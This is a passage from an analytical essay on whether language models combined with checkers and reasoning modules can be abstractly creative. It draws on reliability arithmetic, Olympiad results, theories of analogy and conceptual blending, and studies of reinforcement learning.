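Now suppose that a perfect checker examines each step and the model has up to three independent tries. A step fails only if all three tries are wrong, which has a probability of $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. The chance of completing all 50 steps is

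$$(1 - 0.02^3)^{50} \approx 0.9996$$

But retries don't help if the model never proposes what a step needs. If each step in a 50-step argument has a 1 per cent chance of having this problem, the whole argument can't succeed more often than $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent of the time, however many tries the model gets. An imperfect checker also limits the success rate, because if it accepts one in ten wrong steps, some errors will get through even with unlimited tries.

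| 50 steps, model right 98% of the time per try | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| No checker | 36% |
| Perfect checker, three independent tries | 99.96% |
| Checker that accepts a tenth of wrong steps, unlimited tries | 90% |
| Perfect checker, unlimited tries, 1% of steps out of the model's reach | At most 61% |

Goertzel correctly describes the first row. He also anticipated something like the last row when he warned that a model producing less nonsense might often not know what to say instead. A checker can remove the nonsense, but it doesn't supply the missing step, which is the part of his argument relevant to creativity.

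The first row looks less discouraging when a model improves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level. For an even chance, the length is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

This gives about 34 steps at 98 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A model that improves from 98 to 99.9 per cent may therefore seem hardly better on short questions but manage arguments twenty times as long. Goertzel was right that an error rate low enough to satisfy users can still be too high for long reasoning, but by the same formula, small gains in accuracy can greatly reduce the problem.

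Real models do not have a constant error rate, either. They can notice and correct their own mistakes, which makes long arguments more reliable than the formula predicts. But a model that has already made errors tends to make more, because its earlier output influences what it writes next. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls quickly over long sequences of simple steps, often when the plan is trivial or already supplied, and argues that the task must be divided into parts.

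Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, has become a common test of reasoning in language models. Each additional disk doubles the length of the solution, and models in 2025 failed as the stack grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that many people attributed the failures to a limit on answer length rather than a lack of reasoning ability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution to the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of doing this unaided, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves. The researchers instead gave each move to a separate call to the model, sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded replies that showed signs of trouble. The voting served as a check, without an outside program that knew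 the right move. But the solution follows a known procedure, so no step required a new idea.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a run of 196 dependent tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. A single wrong bit would almost certainly make the result wrong. If each call had a 98 per cent chance of being correct, the whole run would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. When the language model did arithmetic on large numbers itself, the researchers made it reliable by repeating each basic operation and comparing the answers.

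The results in research mathematics are harder to reconcile with Goertzel's argument. GPT-6 Astra could not have solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems if each step of its reasoning had a decent chance of being nonsense and it could not correct its errors. His argument was a fair description of GPT-4, but it no longer holds in mathematics. It is stronger in philosophy and economics, where no program can check whether a step is right.

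### The Olympiad with and without formal modules

Systems that depended on formal modules can be compared with models that did without them by their results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

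Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about a million problems that a language model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs, and was trained further on those that Lean accepted. During the contest it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. In AlphaGeometry 2, a symbolic engine deduced everything it could from a figure, and when it got stuck, a language model suggested an extra point or line to draw. Finding a useful point or line to add is often the creative part of solving a geometry problem.

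People had to translate the contest problems into formal language for AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. The contest's coordinators graded Gemini's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

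The language models also changed between 2024 and 2025, so this comparison does not measure what the formal modules contributed. It does show that a model can reach this standard without using a proof checker while it answers. A checker may still have helped during training, since developers can use one to score answers in reinforcement learning, but neither company has published enough about its training to tell. If one did help, the model's parameters now do part of what the module used to do while the model was answering.

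Harmonic's system Aristotle, which wrote formal proofs in Lean, also reached gold standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Lean can check such proofs automatically, so no expert had to grade them.

### What modules add to a model that already reasons well

Tools can improve a model's score less on tasks it can already do. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model of late 2025, scored 95 per cent without tools on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 100 per cent with a code interpreter. The difference was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 44.4 per cent without tools and 51.4 per cent with web search and code. Search can find facts that the model doesn't know, so the seven-point gain is not purely from better reasoning.

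Weaker models can benefit in a more basic way, by having their arithmetic done for them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined several small, older models on GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to see whether scores fall. Microsoft's phi-2 did worse on the altered problems when it answered in ordinary language, but not when it answered in code. Using code also removed its difficulty with larger numbers, which suggests that its errors came mostly from arithmetic rather than reasoning. Two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, could handle larger numbers but seemed to rely on patterns remembered from training, a problem that a calculator would not fix.

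For strong models, the remaining benefits of external modules are mainly certainty and efficiency. A model can write a correct proof without Lean, but readers then have to check it themselves, which may take experts months if the proof is long and new. Modules also make long searches more efficient, as in AlphaEvolve.

### Misleading symbols

A formal module can only help if the model recognises the task and passes on the right symbols. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether word meanings interfere with this. Four models received a table that replaced the digits, plus sign and equals sign with new symbols, followed by a sum of two numbers with three to five digits. In one case, the symbols for $34825 + 6071 =$ spelled out "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer was 40,896, and a model that replied "Paris" had been misled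 by the meanings of the words.

The researchers used the same five sums with five kinds of symbols and repeated each prompt ten times. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the symbols spelled out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
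| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The meaning of the words clearly affected GPT-4o and r1, although the sum was the same. More surprisingly, the models seldom replied to the sentence itself. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time, even in the last row, and usually got it wrong. (Its scores match r1's exactly in four rows out of five, which is a strange coincidence and may be an error in the table.)

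De Leeuw and colleagues' results are too mixed to support their conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning and only imitate steps learned in training. OpenAI's o1 answered 247 of 250 questions correctly, and its three mistakes were all on the one-word questions. The study also does not compare the models with people, who find it hard to ignore the meanings of words too. In the Stroop test, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour.

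All four models are now old. The researchers also tried a few of the sentences on o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, and report one case where it recognised the sum but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. One case doesn't show how often o3 makes such errors. The planning experiments by Corrêa and colleagues are better evidence about newer systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well with random strings as with meaningful names, so it can manipulate unfamiliar symbols well. But random strings are the easy case in *Semantic Deception*, and this result doesn't show whether misleading words would lower a current model's accuracy more.

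De Leeuw and colleagues also suggest that models lack the understanding to know when to use a tool such as a calculator, but they did not give the models any tools. In their data, GPT-4o always recognised that it had to add numbers. A short program could have replaced the words with digits and added the numbers, and GPT-4o would only have needed to copy the table into the program correctly.

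## What abstract creative thinking requires

Checkers and solvers work only with what they receive, so new ideas in most hybrid systems have to come from the language model or a person. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how people produce such ideas, and their theories imply very different standards for a machine.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, calls an idea or artefact creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She separates ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new in history. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve, the idea is new to her, even though Shakespeare wrote it first. Boden considers the personal kind more important for psychology, which has to explain how anyone comes up with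 an idea that is new to them.

Boden then distinguishes three creative processes. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, whose rules determine what fits. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of benzene. Under the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene couldn't be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

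Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is vague. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so she counts small adjustments as exploration. Some researchers describe transformation as exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that the two still differ because exploration leaves the initial rules unchanged.

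*Creativity identified with transformation*, a commentary on Boden's work, quotes her stricter view that an idea is genuinely original only if the existing rules could not have produced it. This standard would exclude most of what people admire. Boden estimated in 2009 that the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory. She says even Mozart spent most of his time exploring what his rare transformations had made possible.

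Changing the rules is relatively easy for a computer. Boden describes evolutionary programs, early relatives of AlphaEvolve, that altered their own rules at random and produced startling images. But a person had to choose the best images in each generation, because nobody could state their aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. AlphaEvolve's evaluator avoids this problem only for goals that people can express as a score.

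In 2009 Boden thought that combination, the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people, would be the hardest for computers because no program had an adult's store of knowledge and associations. Language models have since acquired something like that store from their training text, but they still have to tell the interesting combinations from the rest.

### Analogy as a match between relations

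Analogy is a kind of combination that researchers have studied closely. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for how people interpret one:

1. Describe each subject as a set of objects, their attributes ("the sun is yellow") and the relations between them ("the planet revolves around the sun").
2. Pair the objects. In the comparison of an atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet.
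3. Discard the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
4. Carry over the relations, and prefer those that belong to a connected system.

The last rule explains why some relations transfer and others don't. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Mass, distance, attraction and motion depend on one another, so that if the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature has no part in that system. The two laws of attraction even have the same form, with masses $m$ in one and electric charges $q$ in the other:

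$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{R^2} \qquad\qquad F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{R^2}$$

Gentner's theory also connects analogy to abstraction. Someone who calls the atom a "central force system" uses the same relations as the solar system analogy but drops the sun and planets. Gentner places analogies and general laws on a continuum along which the objects become less specific. In a later survey, *Analogy* (2025), Gentner reports general agreement that people make analogies by aligning relations.

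The procedure starts from descriptions in which somebody has already picked out the right objects and relations. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, object that this leaves out an essential part of the work. They argue that people build a description of a situation while they look for the analogy, and that no separate module could supply it ready-made. Some of Logic-LM's errors arose at this stage, when GPT-4 chose the wrong concepts for a formula.

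### Analogy as a change of description

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built a program called Copycat to model how descriptions change. It solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what is the same change to ijk?" Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The puzzle is harder with xyz, since no letter follows z. Copycat's alphabet is not circular, so the program can't answer xya.

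Hofstadter and Mitchell, in *The Copycat Project*, describe a design with three parts. A network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite", serves as long-term memory. A workspace holds the letters and whatever structure the program has found in them. Small agents wait in a pool to work on the letters. The program runs roughly as follows:

1. The program picks agents from the pool partly at random, and they group letters and link them to letters in the other string.
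2. Concepts that seem relevant become more active and activate their neighbours.
3. The distances between concepts change with the program's current view of the puzzle. When two concepts are close, one can easily "slip" into the other.
4. The search is scattered at first and narrows as some interpretations begin to look promising.
5. The program adapts the original rule by applying the slippages and produces an answer.

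Mitchell (2001) explains in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* the answer to xyz that many people find most insightful. The string abc is at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so they are mirror images. The a corresponds to the z, "rightmost" slips into "leftmost", and "successor" slips into "predecessor". Replacing the leftmost letter with the one before it gives wyz.

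The same slippages would turn ijk into hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call "downright bizarre", because nothing in that puzzle justifies them. Making good analogies therefore requires a reason to reinterpret something as well as the ability. Mitchell says unlikely interpretations must remain available, but nobody can give all of them equal attention.

*Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* argues that Gentner's and Hofstadter's theories address different aspects of analogy and do not really compete. This seems right, since Gentner's theory explains how people compare two descriptions, and Hofstadter's program Copycat models how they arrive at them. But Copycat starts every puzzle with the same 60 or so concepts, all supplied by its programmers, so it can detect that "opposite" is relevant to a puzzle but can't create the concept itself.

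### Blending and the invention of complex numbers

The theory of conceptual blending tries to explain how a combination can contain more than its parts. In Fauconnier and Turner's account, people link the matching parts of two ideas and copy selected parts of each into a third, the blend. Putting these parts together creates relations that neither original idea had. People then fill gaps with background knowledge and "run" the blend in imagination to see what follows.

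Fauconnier's *Compression and Emergent Structure* applies this to complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. The history of complex numbers also shows the processes that Boden, Gentner and Hofstadter describe.

In 1545 Girolamo Cardano published a formula for solving cubic equations. For $x^3 = 15x + 4$ it gives

$$x = \sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}} + \sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}}$$

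No ordinary number has a negative square, so this looks meaningless, but the equation has an ordinary solution, $x = 4$. Rafael Bombelli calculated with $\sqrt{-1}$ as if it were a number and kept the other rules of algebra. He found that $(2+\sqrt{-1})^3 = 2+\sqrt{-121}$, so the two cube roots are $2+\sqrt{-1}$ and $2-\sqrt{-1}$, which add up to 4.

Mathematicians went on using square roots of negative numbers without believing in them. Fauconnier notes that Bombelli, and later Descartes, Leibniz and Euler, insisted that they were "sophistic", "imaginary" or "impossible". The modern understanding came from geometry, around 1800. Multiplying by −1 turns the number line through 180 degrees. Two turns of 90 degrees have the same effect, so multiplying by a number whose square is −1 should turn the line through 90 degrees, which places that number off the line.

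In Gentner's terms, this carries a system of relations from rotation to multiplication and discards everything else about turning objects. It also resembles Copycat's answer to xyz. Mathematicians were stuck because no number on the line squares to −1, and they let the concept of a number slip from a point on a line to a point in a plane.

In the resulting blend, every number has a size $r$ and an angle $\theta$, and multiplication works like this:

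$$(r_1, \theta_1) \times (r_2, \theta_2) = (r_1 r_2,\ \theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

For example, (2, 30°) times (3, 60°) is (6, 90°). Fauconnier points out that neither original idea contained this operation, since points in a plane could not be multiplied and ordinary numbers had no angles. The theorem that negative numbers have no square roots no longer holds for the new numbers.

| Step | Kind of creativity |
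|---|---|
| Following the cubic formula until it gives $\sqrt{-121}$ | Search within the existing rules |
| Calculating with $\sqrt{-1}$ as a number | Change of rule |
| Matching multiplication with rotation | Combination |
| Treating points in a plane as numbers | Combination and change of rule |
| Proving theorems about the new numbers | Search within the new rules |

The discovery therefore involved each of Boden's three kinds of creativity in turn, and a system that lacked any of them might have got stuck. Fauconnier says that children could easily learn the finished idea, and that the difficulty lay in building the links to arithmetic and geometry. But his theory describes those links after the fact, and doesn't explain why anybody would think of comparing numbers with rotations rather than with something else.

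### The demand that a mind originate its concepts

Some critics of language models ask for more than skilful use of existing concepts. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, TsviBT, the online name of a writer on AI risk, distinguishes copying an idea from someone else from originating one's own understanding of it. An idea that someone originates need not be new to the world, because two people can invent the same thing independently. This is close to Boden's idea of personal novelty, with more emphasis on where the idea came from.

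TsviBT argues that children originate most of their concepts. A child learns to think of chairs largely unaided, then attaches the word "chair" to that concept. In this view, language models instead take the concept from people's use of the word. Demski replies that models are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative". He cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the function's code. TsviBT thinks this shows only that the model can attach a label to something it already understands.

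In the discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), TsviBT proposes testing whether an AI system can come up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as those created by humans. One or two would not be enough, because a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would probably be new and useful. TsviBT would be much more impressed by a model that was the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature.

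Another proposal was to train a model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, then test whether it could learn to answer questions about the concept from a few examples. A commenter, Nick Tarleton, expected that a reasoning model would soon manage something like this by noticing that the same quantity, $\vec{r} \times \vec{p}$, recurred in different problems. TsviBT agreed that this would not be very surprising, and called the original example underspecified. Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone explicitly developed the cross product (the × in that formula), so it was unclear whether the experimenters should remove that too. Important concepts tend to develop gradually across many other ideas, which makes it hard to say exactly what a model would have to invent.

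*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), also by TsviBT, separates novelty that fits into an existing way of thinking from novelty that shifts many parts of it at once. Algebraic notation is an example of the second kind. Writing $1 - x^2 = 0$ instead of describing the equation in words changes how people do nearly everything else in algebra without adding a new mathematical object, so a count of new definitions would miss this contribution.

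### Is human creativity anything more than recombination?

Many people reply that human creativity is itself recombination followed by selection. Raemon, another commenter on TsviBT's essay, argued that very intelligent people mostly combine concepts too, but handle more complexity at once, start with better building blocks and search more efficiently for the useful ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré viewed his own discoveries similarly, according to Federico Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* He thought the unconscious mind tries a vast number of combinations, of which only a tiny fraction are worth anything.

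Complex numbers fit this reply surprisingly well. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton defined them as pairs of ordinary numbers that multiply by the rule

$$(a, b) \times (c, d) = (ac - bd,\ ad + bc)$$

The pair (0, 1) multiplied by itself is (−1, 0), which represents −1. The rule uses only ordinary arithmetic, so in a sense the new concept was a combination of old ones. But there are infinitely many other rules for multiplying pairs. The most obvious one, $(ac, bd)$, is simpler but gives no square root of −1. Someone had to know which rule was worth having, and mathematicians knew only because they had already used complex numbers for nearly three centuries.

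Blind search through combinations of concepts would take too long. A person with 10,000 concepts could form about 167 billion combinations of three, and would need more than 5,000 years to consider each for one second. Creativity may well be recombination plus selection, but that claim explains little without an account of how selection works. Raemon's efficient search and TsviBT's dismissal of the script both concern the difficulty of selecting among so many combinations. Raemon and TsviBT disagree about whether more training of the current kind will overcome it.

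Aschieri calls the missing ability "synthetic intelligence", the creation of general concepts that are worthwhile in their own right. Analytic intelligence solves problems with concepts already present in the premises, the conclusion or the literature. A reader of the essay objected that no human would pass a test that demanded complete independence from earlier ideas, but Aschieri does not demand this. The reader also objected that sceptics could always redefine originality to exclude whatever a machine had just done. This objection is fair unless critics say in advance what would count as original.

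### The individual and humanity as a whole

Hardly anyone changes the rules of a science or an art in a way no one has before. If general intelligence required that, most people would lack it. Boden recalls that the AI pioneer Seymour Papert warned against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of declaring AI a failure because it can't match the greatest human achievements, which most people can't match either.

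An average person changes their own way of thinking. Children learn that there are numbers below zero, and an adult in a new job may realise that their old way of organising things no longer makes sense. Such changes are transformational in Boden's sense even though others have made them before. However, teachers explain many of them, and nobody knows how often people make them unaided. TsviBT guesses that nearly all children have nearly all of the important ability, and that people underestimate how much a child does to build up a world of concepts. To match an average person, a system would need this personal kind of creativity but not a record of historic discoveries.

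*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* sets a much higher standard, defining AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does, which involves working out how to work things out. Meeting that standard does require ideas that are new in history. In the debate with Demski, TsviBT says that most people never have any of the ideas needed to build AGI, and that a genius has perhaps several in a lifetime.

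Humanity needed more than individual genius to meet that standard. Aschieri describes how linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vector spaces, took about two centuries to develop. Gottfried Leibniz and Gabriel Cramer arranged coefficients in grids to solve equations. Later mathematicians, including Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester, began to treat a whole grid as a single object. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann published a geometry without coordinates. His contemporaries ignored it, but in 1888 Giuseppe Peano turned that work into the modern definition of a vector space. A fair comparison with humanity would therefore involve many AI systems building on one another's work for a long time, not one model answering one question.

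An AI system might not need even that to be very powerful. Demski suggests that a model could reach something like the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. Such a system would surpass every expert at answering questions without originating any concepts. It would still fall short of Goertzel's human-capable standard, because ordinary people can originate concepts.

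### Four signs of abstract creativity

These theories suggest four abilities to look for in AI systems: transferring structure to unfamiliar cases, forming useful new concepts, choosing good problems, and judging value soundly without an outside checker. A system could have some of these abilities but not others.

A system that transfers structure recognises the same relations when the objects and wording are different, and changes its description when the first one fails. This is the most basic of the four and the easiest to test. It is also close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Tests must use unfamiliar cases, so Copycat's puzzles are no longer much use, because a language model may have read the answers.

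The best evidence of a new concept's worth is that other people adopt it for problems its inventor did not have in mind. Bombelli needed $\sqrt{-1}$ for cubic equations, but engineers now use it to analyse alternating current. The number of failures matters too, since even TsviBT's script would eventually print something useful. A concept's worth can take decades to become clear, so recent systems may look less creative than they are.

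Cardano came across the square root of a negative number in a puzzle about dividing 10 into two parts but dismissed the result as useless, while Bombelli saw that it was worth pursuing. To test whether a system can recognize which problems are worth pursuing, researchers would have to let it choose its own questions and then see whether the answers led to anything useful. Solving a famous conjecture on request would not be evidence of this ability, however difficult the proof, because someone else chose the problem.

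Judgement of value is the hardest to measure, because a test needs an independent way to tell good ideas from bad ones. A test could have a system rank ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out, then compare its rankings with what happens later. Human experts should do the same exercise, because they also misjudge new ideas, as Grassmann's contemporaries did with his.

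## The argument that added modules do not make a model creative

Goertzel gives his reasons for doubting that hybrids can be creative in several different places. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. Developers train a language model to produce likely continuations of text, which favours the typical over the original.
2. The model learns surface patterns more than deep abstractions, so it can only combine ideas in shallow ways.
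3. A reasoning module deduces or checks, but does not originate ideas.
4. A hybrid therefore inherits the model's lack of creativity.

Goertzel wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's falsehoods and banality have the same source. He called predicting the most probable continuation "an awkward way to proceed" for anyone who wants text that is true, interesting or beautiful. In 2025 he added that a model can write out an abstraction without holding one. In 2026 he told Shapira that language models "in a shallow way recombine what was fed into them". The claim that added modules do not make a model creative fits most of the hybrid designs described earlier.

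Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a combination can do things that none of its parts can do alone. In biological evolution, mutations are random and natural selection only favours some of them over others, yet together they produced wings and eyes. To rule out something similar in a hybrid, Goertzel needs the further claim that the model proposes the necessary ideas too rarely for any practical search to find them.

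### Likely text and typical text

The quantity that prediction training minimises is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so training doesn't teach the model always to choose the most probable one. If one writer in a thousand would take a surprising turn at some point in a story, a perfectly trained model would take it one time in a thousand too.

Software can make the output more typical than this through a setting called temperature, $T$. It replaces each token's probability $p_i$ with

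$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. A temperature above 1 instead makes the rarest token more likely, but this increases the chance of nonsense as well as originality.

Which continuations are likely also depends on the training text. Goertzel's team trained small models on hallucinatory fiction by Philip K. Dick and by Goertzel himself, and used their output as lyrics for his rock band. He found the lyrics more interesting than GPT-4's poems, though he called them "bald imitation" and not fundamental inventiveness. He may be right, but they show that a system trained to predict text need not be banal. He also conceded that one could in principle express truth or aesthetic quality in terms of likely continuations, but objected that the transformers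 of 2023 didn't do this effectively.

Reinforcement learning now does it for any quality that a program can score. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives a formula for the ideal case. If a model produces a correct answer with probability $w$ before training, its probability afterwards is

$$p = \frac{w e^{\beta}}{w e^{\beta} + 1 - w}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours rewarded answers. With $e^{\beta} = 1{,}000$, a correct answer that the model used to give 1 per cent of the time becomes its answer 91 per cent of the time. One that it gave once in a million tries rises to about one in a thousand.

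After such training, the likely answer is the one that tends to pass the check, even if few people would have written it. So the premise that training favours the typical no longer holds in mathematics and programming, though it may still hold in writing, where no program can score quality reliably. But the reward doesn't favour originality either, because a proof checker accepts a routine proof as readily as an ingenious one. Training therefore encourages original methods only when routine ones fail.

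### Potapov's spaceship and the search for abstractions

Goertzel's colleague Alexey Potapov used an example to distinguish shallow combinations from deep ones. An image generator can draw a "cat dragon" or neon pink grass without having seen either, because it only has to combine visual features. Potapov argued that such a generator couldn't use basic information about spaceships and gravity to work out how a spaceship makes a gravitational manoeuvre. This would require a model of how both operate in the physical world, and he thought language models had the same limitation.

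In a gravitational manoeuvre, a spacecraft flies close to a planet to change its speed or direction. Measured from the planet, it leaves as fast as it arrived, so it seems to gain nothing. But the planet is also moving around the sun. Suppose a spacecraft travelling at speed $v$ meets a planet coming the other way at speed $U$. It approaches the planet at a relative speed of $v + U$. If it swings around and leaves in the direction the planet is moving, it still has that speed relative to the planet, so its speed relative to the sun is

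$$v_{\text{out}} = (v + U) + U = v + 2U$$

In this extreme case, a spacecraft travelling at 10 kilometres per second that met Jupiter, which moves at about 13, could leave at 36. To discover the manoeuvre, someone has to look at the same flight from two points of view and notice that the planet's motion accounts for the gain in speed. Pictures of spaceships and planets do not show this.

Asking a current model to explain the manoeuvre would not test Potapov's claim, because the internet contains many explanations of the manoeuvre. Removing them from the training text would raise the same difficulty as the proposed test on angular momentum.

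Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a related experiment that avoids this problem. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. If it had learned something like Newton's law of gravity from the orbits, it should have learned to predict the forces easily. But when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they found a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the transformer failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear.

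This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a deep abstraction. It is weaker evidence about language models, because this transformer was trained only on orbits, without the mathematics or physics that a language model learns from text. People also found the abstraction difficult. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early 1600s, but Isaac Newton didn't publish the law of gravitation that explains them until 1687.

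Other researchers have found abstractions inside transformers. The sequences "cow, tree, cow" and "lamp, fish, lamp" share the pattern ABA, while "cow, tree, tree" follows ABB. To continue such patterns with new words, a model has to represent a word's role separately from the word itself. Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models contain attention units that do this, called "symbol abstraction heads".

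*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes similar units in the first layer of a model trained on this kind of task. The researchers copied internal activity from sequences with one pattern into sequences with the other to test whether the units affected the output. They also checked that the units represented the abstract role, A or B, and not just the particular word. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable split in language models, where the middle layers showed stronger evidence of turning information about particular words into compact rules that don't depend on the vocabulary, while the outer layers mostly preserved and passed on information.

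These results contradict the strongest reading of Goertzel's 2025 remark, because some models hold abstractions internally. But ABA is about as simple as an abstraction can be, and nobody has shown that a model forms an abstraction like the law of gravity in the same way.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, offer a more plausible version of the premise. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already built rigorous abstractions. For other fields, they propose that developers first build explicit abstractions, such as networks of facts and formal rules, and then use them to generate training examples. If they are right, models can use deep concepts but depend on people to create them. However, models may do better in mathematics and programming because of reinforcement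 learning, since programs can check answers in those fields. The observation fits both explanations.

### How many tries a discovery takes

The premise that modules don't originate ideas is mostly true, but it matters less if the model sometimes proposes the right idea by itself. Suppose it does so with probability $p$ on each try, the tries are independent, and a checker always recognises the idea. The chance of finding it within $N$ tries is

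$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Chance per try | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries | 1 billion tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| One in a trillion | One in a billion | One in a million | 0.1% |

A hybrid needs about $0.69/p$ tries for an even chance of producing an idea that has probability $p$ on each try. If each try costs one cent, finding a one-in-a-million idea costs about $7,000, and finding a one-in-a-trillion idea costs about $7 billion. Using computing power to generate and check ideas is therefore practical only when $p$ is not negligible.

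The probability $p$ is almost never exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives some probability to every possible token, and so to every possible text of finite length. In this sense any model "can" write any proof, but so can a program that picks tokens at random. The disagreement about creativity is therefore about how small $p$ is for valuable new ideas.

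Some modules can also make a very unlikely idea much easier to reach. Suppose an idea has four parts and the model proposes each with a probability of one in a thousand. If the module accepts only the complete idea, the model must get all four parts right at once, which has a probability of one in a trillion. If the module instead recognises and saves each correct part, the model needs 1,000 tries per part on average, or 4,000 in total.

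This is how evolutionary search systems such as AlphaEvolve can reach ideas that the model would practically never produce in one step. It works only if partial progress raises the score. Lean, for example, can confirm that a minor result is true, but it can't show whether the result is a step towards the theorem someone wants to prove.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

A developer can also use a checker to score answers during training, which may change $p$ itself. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, and pass@256 roughly measures how many it can solve at all.

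Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@50. If a model solves each of the two problems on a test 10 per cent of the time, its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@50 is over 99 per cent. If training then teaches it always to solve one problem and never the other, its pass@1 rises and its pass@50 falls, both to 50 per cent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared several models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in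 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

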